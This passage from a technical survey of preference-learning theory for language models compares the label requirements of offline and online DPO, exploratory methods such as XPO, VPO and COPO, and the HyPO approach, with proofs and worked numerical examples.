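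### Why new labels looked sufficient

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, to which π⋆ gives probabilities 0.54, 0.36 and 0.10, and the logged pairs contain only A and B. Even with unlimited labels, the DPO loss determines only the ratio of A's probability to B's, which is 3 to 2. A policy with probabilities 0.06, 0.04 and 0.90 therefore has the same loss as π⋆, although it usually produces C, which nobody has judged. Xiong and colleagues prove more generally that DPO on unlimited data recovers π⋆ only if the data distribution gives positive probability to every response that π⋆ can produce.

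New labels correct this kind of error. The faulty policy writes C in most rounds, about 18% of its pairs compare C with A or B, and the labels on those pairs soon show that C is worse. Several authors had blamed DPO's weaknesses on such a mismatch between the data and the policy. *Monte Carlo Tree Search Boosts Reasoning via Iterative Preference Learning* (2024), for instance, describes a large difference between the policy that supplied the pairs and the current policy as a problem.

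Experiments gave some support to the same view. Guo and colleagues found that human judges preferred their online method to both offline methods and classical RLHF. In *BPO* (2024), one extra phase of data collection raised the win rate against human-written text from 72.0% to 80.2% on a summarisation task and from 82.2% to 89.1% on a helpfulness task. Part of that gain may come from BPO also keeping the policy close to the model that generated the data.

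Xiong and colleagues ran a more controlled test on a three-billion-parameter model, using a larger reward model as the labeller. Offline DPO received 77,000 logged pairs. The online version received 25,000 logged pairs and 52,000 new ones, in three rounds. The online version's average reward was 2.67, compared with 2.15 for offline DPO. A third method trained the model on its own responses, scored by a reward model fitted to the logged pairs. It reached 2.59, achieving most of the improvement over offline DPO without new labels from the larger reward model.

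The self-correction argument also has a gap. Labels can correct a policy on the responses it overrates, because it generates them, but it seldom generates the responses it underrates, so those may never be labelled.

### A guarantee with an exploratory second policy

Xiong and colleagues analyse the KL-regularised objective, which the earlier guarantees did not cover. They assume Bradley–Terry labels and a linear reward θ·φ(x,y), with known features of length at most 1 and weights of length at most B. They also assume that the learner can exactly compute the tilted policy for any reward. In their analysis, κ is e^B + 2 + e^(−B), and V and ρ describe the confidence set as before.

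Let π̂ be the tilted policy for estimated weights θ̂, and let z be the average features of π⋆ minus those of π̂. Then

J_β(π⋆) − J_β(π̂) = (θ − θ̂)·z − β · KL(π⋆ ‖ π̂).

The first term is at most ρ·w(π⋆, π̂), where w(π, π′) = √(zᵀV⁻¹z) and z is the difference in average features between π and π′.

With logged data, their learner is pessimistic. It maximises estimated reward minus the KL penalty and minus ρ·w(π, π_ref), and with high probability its policy π̂ satisfies

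J_β(π) − J_β(π̂) ≤ 2ρ · w(π, π_ref)

for every π in the class. Putting π_ref in the place of π makes the right-hand side zero, so the learner never ends up below π_ref, however poor the data. A second version subtracts an uncertainty Γ(x,y) from the reward of each response separately. Its bound is weaker, but DPO can implement it by adding Γ(x,y⁺) − Γ(x,y⁻) inside the σ of the loss. Since nobody has an exact formula for Γ in a neural network, Xiong and colleagues point to heuristics such as the disagreement among several reward models.

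The online learner works in T rounds of m pairs each, which suits developers who collect human labels in weekly batches. One response of each pair comes from π_t, the tilted policy for the current maximum-likelihood reward, with no optimism added. The other comes from an exploratory policy π′, chosen to make w(π′, π_t) as large as possible subject to

β · KL(π′ ‖ π_t) ≤ ρ · w(π′, π_t).

The exploratory policy may move away from π_t only as far as is justified by the information it can gain. With high probability, π⋆ always meets this condition. The left-hand side of the identity above, with π_t in place of π̂, cannot be negative, so β · KL(π⋆ ‖ π_t) is at most ρ·w(π⋆, π_t). The learner's shortfall is then at most ρ·w(π⋆, π_t), which is at most ρ·w(π′, π_t) because π′ has the largest w of all allowed policies.

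By the determinant argument, w(π′, π_t) can exceed roughly 1/√m in only about d log T rounds, since each such round adds m comparisons in a poorly known direction. Once T is larger than that, at least one round has a shortfall of order κ√(d/m), and the learner finds a good round with validation data. Setting this shortfall equal to ε gives

m ≈ κ²d/ε² pairs per round, T ≈ d log T rounds, and about κ²d²/ε² labels in all,

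up to logarithms. With d = 10, B = 1 and ε = 0.1, and leaving out constants, that is 36 rounds of about 26,000 pairs. Halving ε makes each batch four times as large but leaves the number of rounds alone. The total matches the earlier rate for optimistic learners, and the theorem requires neither logged data nor good coverage from π_ref.

A simpler variant draws the second response from π_ref and does not explore deliberately. It needs logged pairs that already cover the difference in features between π⋆ and π_ref. If the numbers of logged and new pairs are similar, as in Meta's Llama 2 project (1.5 million logged and 1.4 million new), the bound is of order κ²(d² + dΛ²)/ε². Here Λ is the coverage term of Zhu and colleagues, measured relative to π_ref. The purely offline bound is κ²dΛ²/ε², so this theorem shows no benefit from the new labels. Xiong and colleagues call the new bound conservative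 because it ignores any coverage the new pairs add. They expect that coverage to improve as π_t approaches π⋆, but they do not prove it, and their reasoning assumes that π_t is already approaching π⋆.

Their experiments don't use the exploratory policy of the theorem either. In the largest one, they draw eight responses from the current policy and use a reward model to choose among them. Taking the best of eight can raise a response's probability at most eightfold, so a one-in-a-million response still has a probability below one in 100,000.

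### An exponential lower bound for passive exploration

In May 2024 Xie and colleagues proved that online DPO can fail on a problem with one prompt and two responses. For any β below log(2)/8 (about 0.087), they showed that there is a reference policy for which this happens. If online DPO starts from that policy and runs for T rounds, with T at most ½·e^(1/(8β)), then with constant probability every policy π_1, …, π_{T+1} falls short of the optimum by at least 1/8.

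In the proof, the good response has a reward of 1 and the other has a reward of 1/2. The reference policy generates the good response with probability p = e^(−1/(8β)), and the class Π contains only π_ref and π⋆. Realizability holds and coverability is at most 2, so the problem is easy by either measure.

In the first round, the learner draws both responses from π_ref. Both are the inferior response with probability (1 − p)², which is at least 1 − 2p. The two implicit rewards in the DPO loss then cancel, so the loss is −log σ(0) = log 2 for either policy. The proof breaks the tie in favour of π_ref, so the second round repeats the first, and this continues until the good response appears. The probability that it hasn't appeared after T rounds is (1 − p)^(2T), which is about 0.36 or 0.37 at T = 1/(2p) = ½·e^(1/(8β)).

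It remains to show that π_ref is a poor policy. Always writing the good response earns a reward of 1 and incurs a KL penalty of β log(1/p) = 1/8, so the optimal value is at least 7/8. The reference policy incurs no penalty and has value 1/2 + p/2, which is at most 3/4 because p is below 1/2. The difference is at least 1/8, and it approaches 3/8 as β shrinks.

| β | How often π_ref writes the good response | Rounds covered by the bound |
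|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 in 12 | 6 |
| 0.02 | 1 in 518 | 259 |
| 0.01 | 1 in 268,000 | 134,000 |

Offline DPO and iterative DPO also fail on this construction if one counts pairs instead of rounds, because their pairs would come from π_ref too. On-policy sampling does not prevent this, because the policy being trained is still π_ref. The exploratory policy of Xiong and colleagues avoids the failure. Their condition allows a move from π_ref to the good response as long as the uncertainty about the reward gap is larger than the KL penalty for the move, which is β · KL = 1/8 whatever the value of β. Xie and colleagues instead propose adding an exploration bonus to the DPO loss.

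The bound depends as much on π_ref rarely writing the good response as on a small β. If π_ref writes that response with a fixed probability p, the wait for it is about 1/(2p) rounds for any β. The bound is exponential because the proof picks a rarer response for each smaller β. The proof can't make the response arbitrarily rare, because below a probability of about e^(−1/(2β)), the KL penalty for always writing it would exceed the reward it adds. A small β thus makes it worth finding responses that are too rare for passive sampling to find.

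"Small" here means small relative to differences in reward. Both papers use β = 0.1 in their experiments, which is above the proposition's limit. But multiplying the rewards and β by ten changes none of the policies or round counts, so with rewards of 10 and 5, the wait at β = 0.1 is again 134,000 rounds.

The proof assumes that the learner stays at π_ref when the data do not distinguish it from π⋆. Ordinary training does the same, because the loss on two identical responses is flat and its gradient is therefore zero. A learner that chose π⋆ in a tie would succeed at once, but it would be exploring deliberately, since it would prefer an untested policy without evidence from the data.

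A more serious limitation is that labels on the inferior response give no information about the good one, whereas in a language model they might. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) proves that online DPO converges in a simplified model where each prompt has a target number and a response's reward falls with the square of its distance from the target. In that model, comparing two poor responses still gives information about where the target lies.

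The proposition also does not establish how fast the learner improves once the good response has appeared. In the proof's example, it improves quickly. The good response wins its first comparison with probability 62%, and a single win makes π⋆ the better fit. At β = 0.05, the learner writes the good response more than 99.9% of the time after that win.

Xie and colleagues remark that drawing both responses from the current policy can also fail, even when π_ref has good coverage. Suppose the two rewards are the same as before, π_ref writes each response half the time, and Π also contains the mirror image of π⋆, which favours the inferior response just as strongly. The inferior response has a 38% chance of winning the first comparison between the two, and if it does, the mirror image fits the data best. At β = 0.05, the mirror image writes the better response once in 22,000 attempts, so the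 next pair containing both responses takes about 11,000 rounds to arrive. If the second response always came from π_ref, half of all pairs would still contain both. Kim and colleagues later proved, however, that on-policy DPO converges quickly under suitable conditions on coverage and batch size.

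## Optimism added to the DPO loss, May 2024

An online learner that relies on its own randomness may need a number of rounds exponential in 1/β to find a rare good response. Optimistic learners avoid this, but the methods known before 2024 either needed a linear reward or had to search through every hypothesis that fits the labels, a search that is impossible for a language model. At the end of May 2024, three groups independently posted methods that make DPO optimistic by adding one term to its loss. Xie and colleagues proved the most general guarantee of the three, for their algorithm Exploratory Preference Optimization (XPO).

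### The XPO algorithm

The learner starts with π_1 = π_ref, an empty dataset and a positive number α that sets the strength of exploration. Round t has four steps:

1. The learner receives a prompt x_t and draws one response y_t from its current policy π_t and another, y′_t, from π_ref.
2. A labeller picks the better of the two.
3. The learner adds the labelled pair to its dataset.
4. The next policy π_{t+1} is the member of Π that minimises

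α · Σ_{i=1..t} log π(y′_i | x_i) + L_t(π),

where L_t is the DPO loss over all t pairs so far. After T rounds the learner returns whichever of its policies has the highest J_β, which it can estimate on validation data.

With α = 0 this is online DPO, except that online DPO draws both responses from π_t. The extra term needs no additional labels or samples, because the responses from π_ref are already in the dataset.

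### Why a lower log-probability is optimistic

The extra term rewards a policy for giving low probability to what π_ref wrote. It contains no estimate of uncertainty, so its connection with optimism isn't obvious. The connection comes from the closed form of the optimal policy. Write V⋆(x) = β log Z(x) for the value that the best policy achieves on prompt x. Then for every response y,

β log(π⋆(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) = r(x,y) − V⋆(x).

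If π⋆ rarely generates the responses that π_ref usually generates, the left-hand side is very negative for those responses. Their rewards are therefore far below V⋆, so much better responses must exist.

The same reasoning applies to any candidate π, because π is the optimal policy for its own implicit reward, β log(π/π_ref). If that implicit reward were the true one, moving from π_ref to π would raise the objective by

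G(π) = −β · E[log(π(y′ | x)/π_ref(y′ | x))], with y′ drawn from π_ref.

This is also β · KL(π_ref ‖ π). Apart from sampling noise and a constant that is the same for all policies, the learner in step 4 minimises

L_t(π) − (α/β) · t · G(π).

It therefore looks for a policy that fits the labels well and would improve greatly on π_ref if its implicit reward were right. The ratio α/β sets how much fit the learner gives up for a larger G.

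The two-response problem used to prove the lower bound for online DPO shows the effect of optimism. At β = 0.01, the good response is so rare under π_ref that the first round almost certainly produces two copies of the inferior response. The DPO loss is then the same for both candidates, π_ref and π⋆, but the log-probability of the inferior response is about 0 under π_ref and −37.5 under π⋆. Any positive α therefore makes the total loss lower for π⋆, and the good response is produced in round 2. Online DPO may still not have produced it after 134,000 rounds.

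Optimism can also favour the worse response. Suppose the rare response is worse than the common one by 1/2, and the learner chooses between policy A, which is optimal if the rare response is better by 1/2, and policy B, which is optimal if it is worse by 1/2. The learner first chooses A, which writes the rare response almost every time. Each round then compares the rare response with the common one, and the rare response wins only 38% of the time. On average, each label raises A's loss relative to B's by 0.12, while the exploration term favours A by 37.5α per round. The learner therefore switches to B if α is below about 0.003. With α = 0.01, it would probably keep writing the inferior response indefinitely. A guarantee therefore requires α to be small enough for the labels to outweigh the exploration term.

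### The guarantee

The theorem has five assumptions:

- Labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, and the reward of a complete response lies between 0 and R_max.
- The class Π contains π⋆.
- For every policy in Π and every response, log(π/π_ref) lies between −V_max/β and V_max/β.
- Nothing random happens after the prompt except the policy's own choice of tokens.
- The coverability C_cov(Π) is finite.

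The third assumption rules out policies that give zero probability to any response that π_ref can produce. V_max bounds the implicit reward. For policies that are tilts of π_ref by a reward between 0 and R_max, V_max is at most R_max.

The fourth assumption matters when one treats each token as a separate action. Let s be the text so far, a the next token and s′ the text after it. The optimal policy then satisfies

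β log(π⋆(a | s)/π_ref(a | s)) = r(s,a) + V⋆(s′) − V⋆(s).

Adding this up over a response cancels the intermediate values and leaves r(x,y) − V⋆(x), the identity used above. Ordinary text generation meets the assumption exactly. If a model called a search engine halfway through its response, however, s′ would depend on the result, so the right-hand side would contain an average over possible results and the cancellation would fail for individual responses. Xie and colleagues believe that the DPO loss is unsuitable for such cases without changes.

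Under these conditions, let

α = c · β / ((V_max + R_max) · e^(2R_max)) · √( log(|Π|T/δ) / (T · C_cov(Π)) )

for a suitable absolute constant c. With probability at least 1 − δ, the policy π̂ that XPO returns satisfies

J_β(π⋆) − J_β(π̂) ≤ c′ · (V_max + R_max) · e^(2R_max) · √( C_cov(Π) · log(|Π|T/δ) · log²T / T ),

where c′ is another absolute constant. Setting the right-hand side equal to ε and solving for T gives

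T ≈ (V_max + R_max)² · e^(4R_max) · C_cov(Π) · log(|Π|/δ) / ε²,

up to constants and powers of log T. Each round uses one label, so T is also the number of labels.

This bound has no explicit factor of e^(1/β). In the two-response problem, lowering β from 0.01 to 0.005 lengthens online DPO's wait from 134,000 rounds to about 36 billion, but XPO's bound does not grow, because C_cov stays at most 2. The lack of this factor also lets the bound cover the case where the only goal is to maximise reward. A policy that always writes a one-in-a-million response has a KL divergence of about 14 from π_ref, so at β = 0.001 the KL penalty for matching it is only 0.014. The learner can use a β this small without increasing the guaranteed number of labels, as long as V_max and C_cov stay bounded.

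The bound is numerically very loose. For two responses with a reward gap of 1, two candidate policies, ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and c′ = 1, it is about 44,000 labels without the logarithms and about 400 million with them. A majority vote over 29 direct comparisons picks the better response more than 99% of the time.

### What coverability contributes

The definition of coverability allows π_ref as a data distribution, so C_cov is at most e^(V_max/β). If the policy class Π is rich enough, the exponential factor can reappear in the bound through C_cov. If Π contains, for every response, a policy that puts nearly all its probability on that response, C_cov is close to the number of responses, which for text is a number like 10^470. The theorem is therefore useful only if the policies in Π overlap a great deal. Xie and colleagues note that this can happen when policies are highly correlated or spread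 their probability widely, but they do not estimate C_cov for any actual language model.

Coverability does not account for structure in the reward. With a linear reward, for example, a few comparisons give information about every response, yet C_cov can still be enormous. Xie and colleagues therefore prove a more general theorem that replaces C_cov with the Sequential Extrapolation Coefficient. In each round, the squared error of the current policy's implicit reward on new pairs is divided by the total squared error of the same implicit reward on pairs from earlier rounds. The coefficient is the largest possible sum of these ratios over T rounds. It is large if the policies' implicit rewards can keep fitting earlier pairs while being wrong about the next one.

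The coefficient is at most a constant times C_cov · log T, and for rewards linear in d features it is about d, regardless of the number of responses. When log|Π| is also of order d, XPO needs about R_max² · e^(4R_max) · d²/ε² labels. XPO therefore matches the dependence on d and ε of earlier optimistic methods for linear rewards, without having to construct a confidence set.

Xie and colleagues call their result a strict improvement over guarantees for logged data and for passive exploration. This is correct if those guarantees depend on all-policy concentrability, which is never smaller than coverability. But pessimistic methods for logged data require only single-policy concentrability. In the earlier problem with K responses, single-policy concentrability is 2, while coverability is K.

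### How the proof works

The proof tracks how wrong each policy is about differences in reward. For a policy π and a pair of responses, let

D_π(y, y′) = [β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) − β log(π(y′)/π_ref(y′))] − [r(y) − r(y′)].

The first bracket is the reward gap that π implies, and the second is the true reward gap. D is zero on every pair when π = π⋆, by the identity for π⋆.

**Splitting the loss.** The objective J_β(π⋆) equals V⋆, and V⋆ equals r(y′) − β log(π⋆(y′)/π_ref(y′)) for every response y′. One can therefore average this expression over responses from π_ref without changing it. Subtracting J_β(π), then adding and subtracting E[β log(π(y′)/π_ref(y′))], gives

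J_β(π⋆) − J_β(π) = β · E[log π(y′) − log π⋆(y′)] + E[D_π(y, y′)],

with y from π and y′ from π_ref. The first term is negative when π is more optimistic than π⋆, that is, when it gives even less probability to the responses of π_ref. The second is the average error of π on pairs with one response from π and one from π_ref. XPO collects exactly this kind of pair.

When the learner computes π_t, the available labels come from pairs that earlier policies generated. These labels limit the squared error of π_t on the old pairs, but its loss depends on new ones. Xie and colleagues relate the two with an argument from the 2022 paper on coverability. Let μ be the data distribution that attains C_cov, so every policy in Π gives response y a probability of at most C_cov · μ(y). A response y is unfamiliar until the probabilities that past policies gave it add up to C_cov · μ(y). While y is unfamiliar,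 the probabilities that new policies give it add up to at most about 2C_cov · μ(y). Summed over all responses, unfamiliar ones therefore account for the equivalent of at most about 2C_cov rounds of draws.

Once y is familiar, the old data contain it often enough to be informative. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then relates the new errors to the old squared errors through sums of the form

Σ_t π_t(y) / ( Σ_{i<t} π_i(y) + C_cov · μ(y) ).

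In this sum each round's probability is divided by roughly the total before it, so the sum grows only like log T, as 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … does. Altogether,

Σ_t E[D_t] ≤ √( 8 · C_cov · log T · Σ_t S_t ) + a term of order V_max · C_cov,

where D_t is the error of π_t and S_t is the sum of its expected squared errors over all earlier rounds. The second response comes from the same distribution in every round, so its probability cancels when one compares new pairs with old ones. Only the coverage of the first response matters.

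**Comparison with π⋆.** The learner chose π_t because it minimises the combined loss, and realizability makes π⋆ one of the candidates. The combined loss of π_t is therefore no higher than that of π⋆. The counting argument for maximum likelihood turns this into a statement about expected errors. Let M = 8(V_max + R_max) · e^(2R_max). With high probability, in every round,

α · E[log π_t(y′) − log π⋆(y′)] + S_t/(M²(t − 1)) ≤ 2 log(2|Π|T/δ)/(t − 1) + sampling noise.

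So π_t cannot be much less optimistic than π⋆, and it can have large errors on past pairs only if it is much more optimistic.

The factor M converts errors in win probability into errors in reward, as κ does in the earlier bounds. The lemma for this step treats implied gaps separately only when they exceed 2R_max, and the slope of σ at that threshold is about e^(−2R_max). Setting the threshold at R_max + 1 instead would reduce the factor to order e^(R_max) without changing the algorithm. Xie and colleagues regard some exponential dependence on R_max as intrinsic to the Bradley–Terry model, but *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) removed it with a different algorithm.

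**Choosing α.** Combining the three steps and leaving out smaller terms, the average loss over T rounds is at most of order

(α/β) · M² · C_cov · log T + (β/α) · log(|Π|T/δ) · log T / T.

The first term grows with α because a strongly optimistic learner tolerates policies that fit the labels badly. The second grows as α shrinks, since chance results can then make π⋆ look worse than it is and the exploration term is too weak to compensate. The two are equal when

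α/β = (1/M) · √( log(|Π|T/δ) / (C_cov · T) ),

and each is then M · √(C_cov · log(|Π|T/δ) · log²T / T), which is the bound in the theorem. To set α this way, the learner would have to know R_max, V_max, C_cov and T in advance.

The argument bounds the average loss over all rounds, not only the loss of the best policy. *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?* (2025) therefore restates the theorem as a bound on average regret and uses XPO as an example of an online learner with low regret.

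### Changes in the published version

The preprint of 30 May 2024 and the version published at the ICLR conference in 2025 contain the same main theorem. The published version adds a result for learners that collect K pairs between updates. Its error bound is of order

V_max · C_cov/T + (V_max + R_max) · e^(2R_max) · √( C_cov · log(|Π|T/δ) · log²T / (KT) ),

where T now counts updates. The first term falls below ε after about V_max · C_cov/ε updates, and a large enough K takes care of the second. In the two-response example that is about 20 updates, up to constants and logarithms, instead of one after every label. The total number of labels keeps its order of 1/ε², so batching saves computation and waiting time but not labels. For linear rewards, the batched method of Xiong and colleagues needs a number of rounds that hardly depends on ε at all.

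The published version also strengthens the case against passive exploration. The original lower bound used a specially chosen π_ref, which left open whether a better reference policy would solve the problem. The new proposition covers any π_ref over K responses, with a reward of 1 for the response least likely under π_ref and 0 for the others. For small enough β and K between 4 and e^(1/(8β)), online DPO fails for up to K/2 rounds with constant probability. The policy class again contains only π_ref and π⋆, so its coverability is bounded by a constant and XPO's guarantee still applies.

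In the preprint, Xie and colleagues described XPO as "practical" and reported promising results on language models. In the published version, they removed the experiments, called XPO "simple" and described the paper's focus as purely theoretical. They acknowledge in both versions that the exploration term makes the loss non-convex, so ordinary training may not find the minimiser that the theorem requires.

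### VPO, SELM and the calibration policy

Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, reach almost the same loss from the side of the reward model. Their method, VPO, fits a reward to the labels by maximum likelihood, with a bonus for rewards under which the best policy would achieve a high value. Taken literally, this bonus has no limit. Adding a million to every reward changes no label probability and raises the value by a million. Cen and colleagues therefore require the average reward under some fixed calibration policy π_cal to be zero. With that constraint, the value of the best policy for a reward is

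−β · E[log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x)], with y drawn from π_cal,

where π is the optimal policy for that reward. The learner can again work with policies alone and add a multiple of the average of log π(y | x) to the DPO loss. If π_cal is π_ref, this is XPO's exploration term. Reversing its sign gives a pessimistic method for logged data.

VPO differs from XPO in drawing both responses from the current policy, and its guarantee is weaker. Cen and colleagues assume a linear reward with d features of length at most 1 and weights of length at most B. Their regret bound is of order

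e^(2B + B/β) · √(S · d · T),

up to logarithms, where S is the largest value of π_cal/π_ref. About e^(4B + 2B/β) · S · d/ε² labels then suffice. With B = 1, the exponential factor in that number is about 3,000 at β = 0.5 and 26 billion at β = 0.1. The growth in T matches that of standard optimistic methods, but the theorem doesn't show that VPO escapes the exponential cost of passive exploration. In a simulation with ten responses and β = 1, VPO had slightly more regret than plain maximum likelihood over the first 100 rounds and less in the long run.

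*Self-Exploring Language Models* (2024) introduced SELM, the third method from May 2024. SELM also adds an optimistic term when fitting the reward and then rewrites the reward in terms of the policy, which leads to a similar modified DPO loss. The evidence for it is experimental, and Xie and colleagues note that the paper gives no bound on the number of labels needed.

### Where the second response should come from

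The mirror-image example showed how drawing both responses from the current policy can fail even when π_ref has good coverage. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) proves that VPO can fail in this way, so the exponential factor in VPO's bound is not just a result of loose analysis.

The example has one prompt and three responses, one with a reward of 1 and two with a reward of 0. The reference policy generates each response with probability 1/3, so its coverage is close to the best possible. The calibration policy generates the best response with probability greater than 1/2. The learner's reward class includes every function with values between 0 and r_max.

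With probability 4/9, neither response in the first round is the best one. The label then gives information only about the gap between the two inferior responses. The data don't compare either one with the best response, so the optimistic estimate puts the better-looking of the two ahead of the best response by r_max, the largest gap allowed. The next policy produces the best response with probability at most 1/(2 + e^(r_max/β)), which is about one in 22,000 when r_max is 1 and β is 0.1. The following round therefore almost certainly compares inferior responses again, leaving the best response untested and its estimated reward low.

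Li and Yan prove that if r_max/β is at least 3, then for any α, with probability at least 0.16, the loss stays above 1/2 in every round from the second up to ½ · e^(r_max/β). For the numbers above, that is about 11,000 rounds. The learner is uncertain about the gap between its own responses and those of π_cal, but it only requests comparisons among its own. If the second response in each pair came from π_cal, more than half of all pairs would include the best response.

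XPO avoids this mismatch by drawing both the second response and the responses in the exploration term from π_ref. Xie and colleagues show that any other fixed policy can replace π_ref in both places. They also suggest drawing the second response from a randomly chosen earlier policy. Their general theorem allows this, but their proof that coverability controls the Sequential Extrapolation Coefficient applies only when the second response comes from a fixed policy.

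A fixed second policy has a drawback of its own when its responses are poor. Li and Yan give an example with rewards 0, r_max − 2 and r_max, in which π_ref nearly always writes the response with reward 0. If r_max is 10, the other two responses lose to the poor one in only about one in 3,000 and one in 22,000 comparisons, respectively. With probability at least 1/64, a learner that compares everything with the poor response cannot distinguish the two good ones for up to about 11,000 rounds, provided π_ref writes them rarely enough. The theorem guarantees a loss of at least 0.01 in those rounds, but at β = 0.1 the loss is about 0.93 because the learner's policy splits its probability evenly between the two good responses.

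This is consistent with the guarantee for XPO, because the wait is exponential in the reward range rather than in 1/β, and XPO's bound already contains e^(4R_max), which is about 2 × 10^17 for a range of 10. The example shows that the sampling rule itself causes some exponential dependence on the reward range, which a sharper proof cannot remove. Li and Yan propose comparing each policy with the previous round's policy, whose responses improve as training goes on.

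### A bonus that counts responses

The exploration term in XPO and VPO depends only on the policy's probabilities, so for a given policy it is the same however often the learner has compared a response. Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2025) object in *Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration* that such methods lack a guarantee of systematic exploration based on confidence in the learned reward. This criticism goes too far in the case of XPO. Its exploration term doesn't measure confidence, but its theorem covers that term together with the DPO loss, which penalises a policy more heavily the more labels contradict it.

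Their alternative, COPO, uses an explicit measure of uncertainty. Bai and colleagues assume a linear reward with known features of length at most 1 and weights of length at most B. Σ is again the average of z zᵀ over the feature differences z of the compared pairs. The learner picks the policy that maximises its estimated objective plus

ξ · √( mᵀ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ m ), where m is the policy's average feature vector,

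and ξ is the radius of the confidence set for the weights. The bonus is large when the policy writes responses whose features lie in a direction that few comparisons have covered.

With one new pair per round, Bai and colleagues obtain regret of order κd√T, up to logarithmic factors, where κ = e^B + 2 + e^(−B). This matches the rate of earlier optimistic methods for linear rewards, but holds for the KL-regularised objective, with no factor of e^(1/β). The theorem statement does not specify how the learner draws the two responses. The choice matters here too, because two identical responses have z = 0 and add nothing to Σ, however large the bonus that led to them.

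| Method | Assumption on rewards | Labels for an error of ε, up to constants and logarithms | Explicit factor exponential in 1/β |
|---|---|---|---|
| XPO | Π contains π⋆ | (V_max + R_max)² · e^(4R_max) · C_cov · log(size of Π) / ε² | No |
| VPO | Linear in d features | e^(4B + 2B/β) · S · d / ε² | Yes |
| SELM | – | No guarantee | – |
| COPO | Linear in d features | κ² · d² / ε² | No |

Computing the matrix bonus for a full language model would be difficult, so Bai and colleagues use the special case in which every prompt–response pair has its own feature. The bonus then becomes the average of 1/√(N(x,y) + λ) over the policy's responses, where N(x,y) is the number of times the pair has appeared in the data. This is a standard exploration bonus in reinforcement learning, but it is useless for text without modification, because a long response almost never appears twice and nearly every count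 is zero.

COPO replaces the count with an estimate from a small neural network. Each time a response appears in the data, the algorithm attaches a list of random signs to it, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and trains the network to predict them from the response's hidden state. For a response that has appeared m times, the best prediction at each position in the list is the average of the m signs there. The expected square of that average is 1/m, so the outputs have size 1 for a response seen once and about 0.1 for one seen 100 times, matching the 1/√N in the bonus. Responses with similar hidden states get similar outputs, so a new response that closely resembles old ones is not treated as new.

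The regret theorem does not cover the algorithm Bai and colleagues run. For each prompt, the algorithm generates one new response, uses an existing reward model to rank it against two logged responses, and trains on the best and worst of the three. It also replaces π_ref with the latest policy after every iteration, which weakens the KL penalty as training continues.

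## Logged preferences compared with online labels, June and July 2024

Soon after XPO, two papers showed more precisely what methods can achieve with logged preferences. In June 2024, Song and colleagues described a case in which DPO fails on logged pairs but classical RLHF succeeds with the same labels. In July, Huang and colleagues modified DPO to make it pessimistic, which gave a guarantee that is better than XPO's on some problems and worse on others.

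### What DPO requires of logged pairs

Song and colleagues study the case where π_ref generates n pairs before training. They measure global coverage by all-policy concentrability, C_glo, and prove that DPO can fail completely if C_glo is infinite.

The example from Song and colleagues has one prompt and three responses, A, B and C, and π_ref never produces C. As in the earlier example whose logged pairs contained only A and B, the DPO loss does not determine C's probability. Song and colleagues assume that DPO's implicit reward is close to the true reward, with a root-mean-square error of at most η over the responses of π_ref. This is more than labels could ensure, because they determine only differences in reward. A policy that multiplies the optimal probabilities of A and B by e^(−η/β) meets this assumption, because its implicit reward is too low by exactly η on both. The remaining probability,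 1 − e^(−η/β), goes to C. With η = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the policy produces C 9.5% of the time. Since π_ref never does, the KL penalty is infinite and J_β is −∞.

The example does not strictly apply to language models, because they give every response a positive probability. The papers by Xie and colleagues and by Huang and colleagues also define the DPO loss as infinite for any policy that can produce a response π_ref cannot, which would exclude the example. But a milder version does apply. Suppose π_ref produces C with a tiny probability q. An error on C then has almost no weight in an average over π_ref. The KL penalty for producing C 9.5% of the time, however, is about 0.0095 · log(1/q), which grows without limit as q shrinks. At q = e^(−100), which is plausible for a text of 100 tokens, the penalty is about 0.9.

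Finite global coverage is enough for a guarantee. The shortfall of a policy that is optimal for an estimated reward is at most the average error in the estimated gap r(y) − r(y′), where y comes from π⋆ and y′ from the learned policy. The data contain only pairs from π_ref. Each of the two changes of distribution can multiply the squared error by C_glo, so the shortfall is at most of order C_glo · η. With the usual rate for maximum likelihood, DPO then needs about

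κ² · C_glo² · log(|Π|/δ) / ε²

labels, where κ again measures how flat σ can be. The same paper proves a similar failure for Identity Preference Optimization, a relative of DPO that replaces the logistic loss with a squared one.

### What a bounded reward model changes

Classical RLHF fits an explicit reward model r̂ to the same pairs, and Song and colleagues assume that every r̂ in the class stays between −R and R. The trained policy π̂ is the exponential tilt of π_ref by r̂, so

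log(π̂(y)/π_ref(y)) = r̂(y)/β − log Z.

By Jensen's inequality, log Z is at least the average of r̂/β under π_ref. Averaging the identity over π̂ therefore gives KL(π̂ ‖ π_ref) ≤ 2R/β. The guarantee for RLHF has the same form as the one for DPO, but with C_glo replaced by the largest density ratio among policies within this KL distance of π_ref. In the three-response example, a bounded r̂ may give C too high a reward, but π̂ still gives C zero probability because it multiplies C's zero probability under π_ref by a finite factor.

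The paper calls this method online, but all the labels it uses come from the log. The result therefore compares two ways of using the same logged preferences, and does not measure the value of asking a labeller about new responses.

The separation depends on the bound on rewards. Song and colleagues concede that RLHF fails on the same example if the estimated reward of C can grow without limit. They defend the bound on the grounds that developers routinely clip or normalise rewards, and they argue that DPO's implicit reward has no natural bound. However, XPO's theorem assumes a bound on the implicit reward, V_max, which would exclude the failing policy. This dependence on the bound is consistent with the later result of Swamy and colleagues that RLHF and DPO agree when the reward model and the policy can express the same rewards. The example does not meet that condition, because only DPO's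 implicit reward can be infinite.

When β is small, the KL limit also excludes very little. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, the limit is 20. A policy within that limit could write, every time, a response that has a probability of two in a billion under π_ref. Or it could write, a tenth of the time, a response that has probability e^(−200) under π_ref, which is a density ratio of about 10^86. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the ratio can be exponentially large and assume that it is moderate. The tilt formula directly gives a better bound on π̂/π_ref, e^(2R/β), but that is still about 485 million here.

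### HyPO

DPO is derived from a KL-regularised objective, but its loss uses β only in the implicit rewards of logged responses, so it does not limit how far the policy diverges from π_ref on other text. Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO), which Song and colleagues developed from their analysis, adds that limit.

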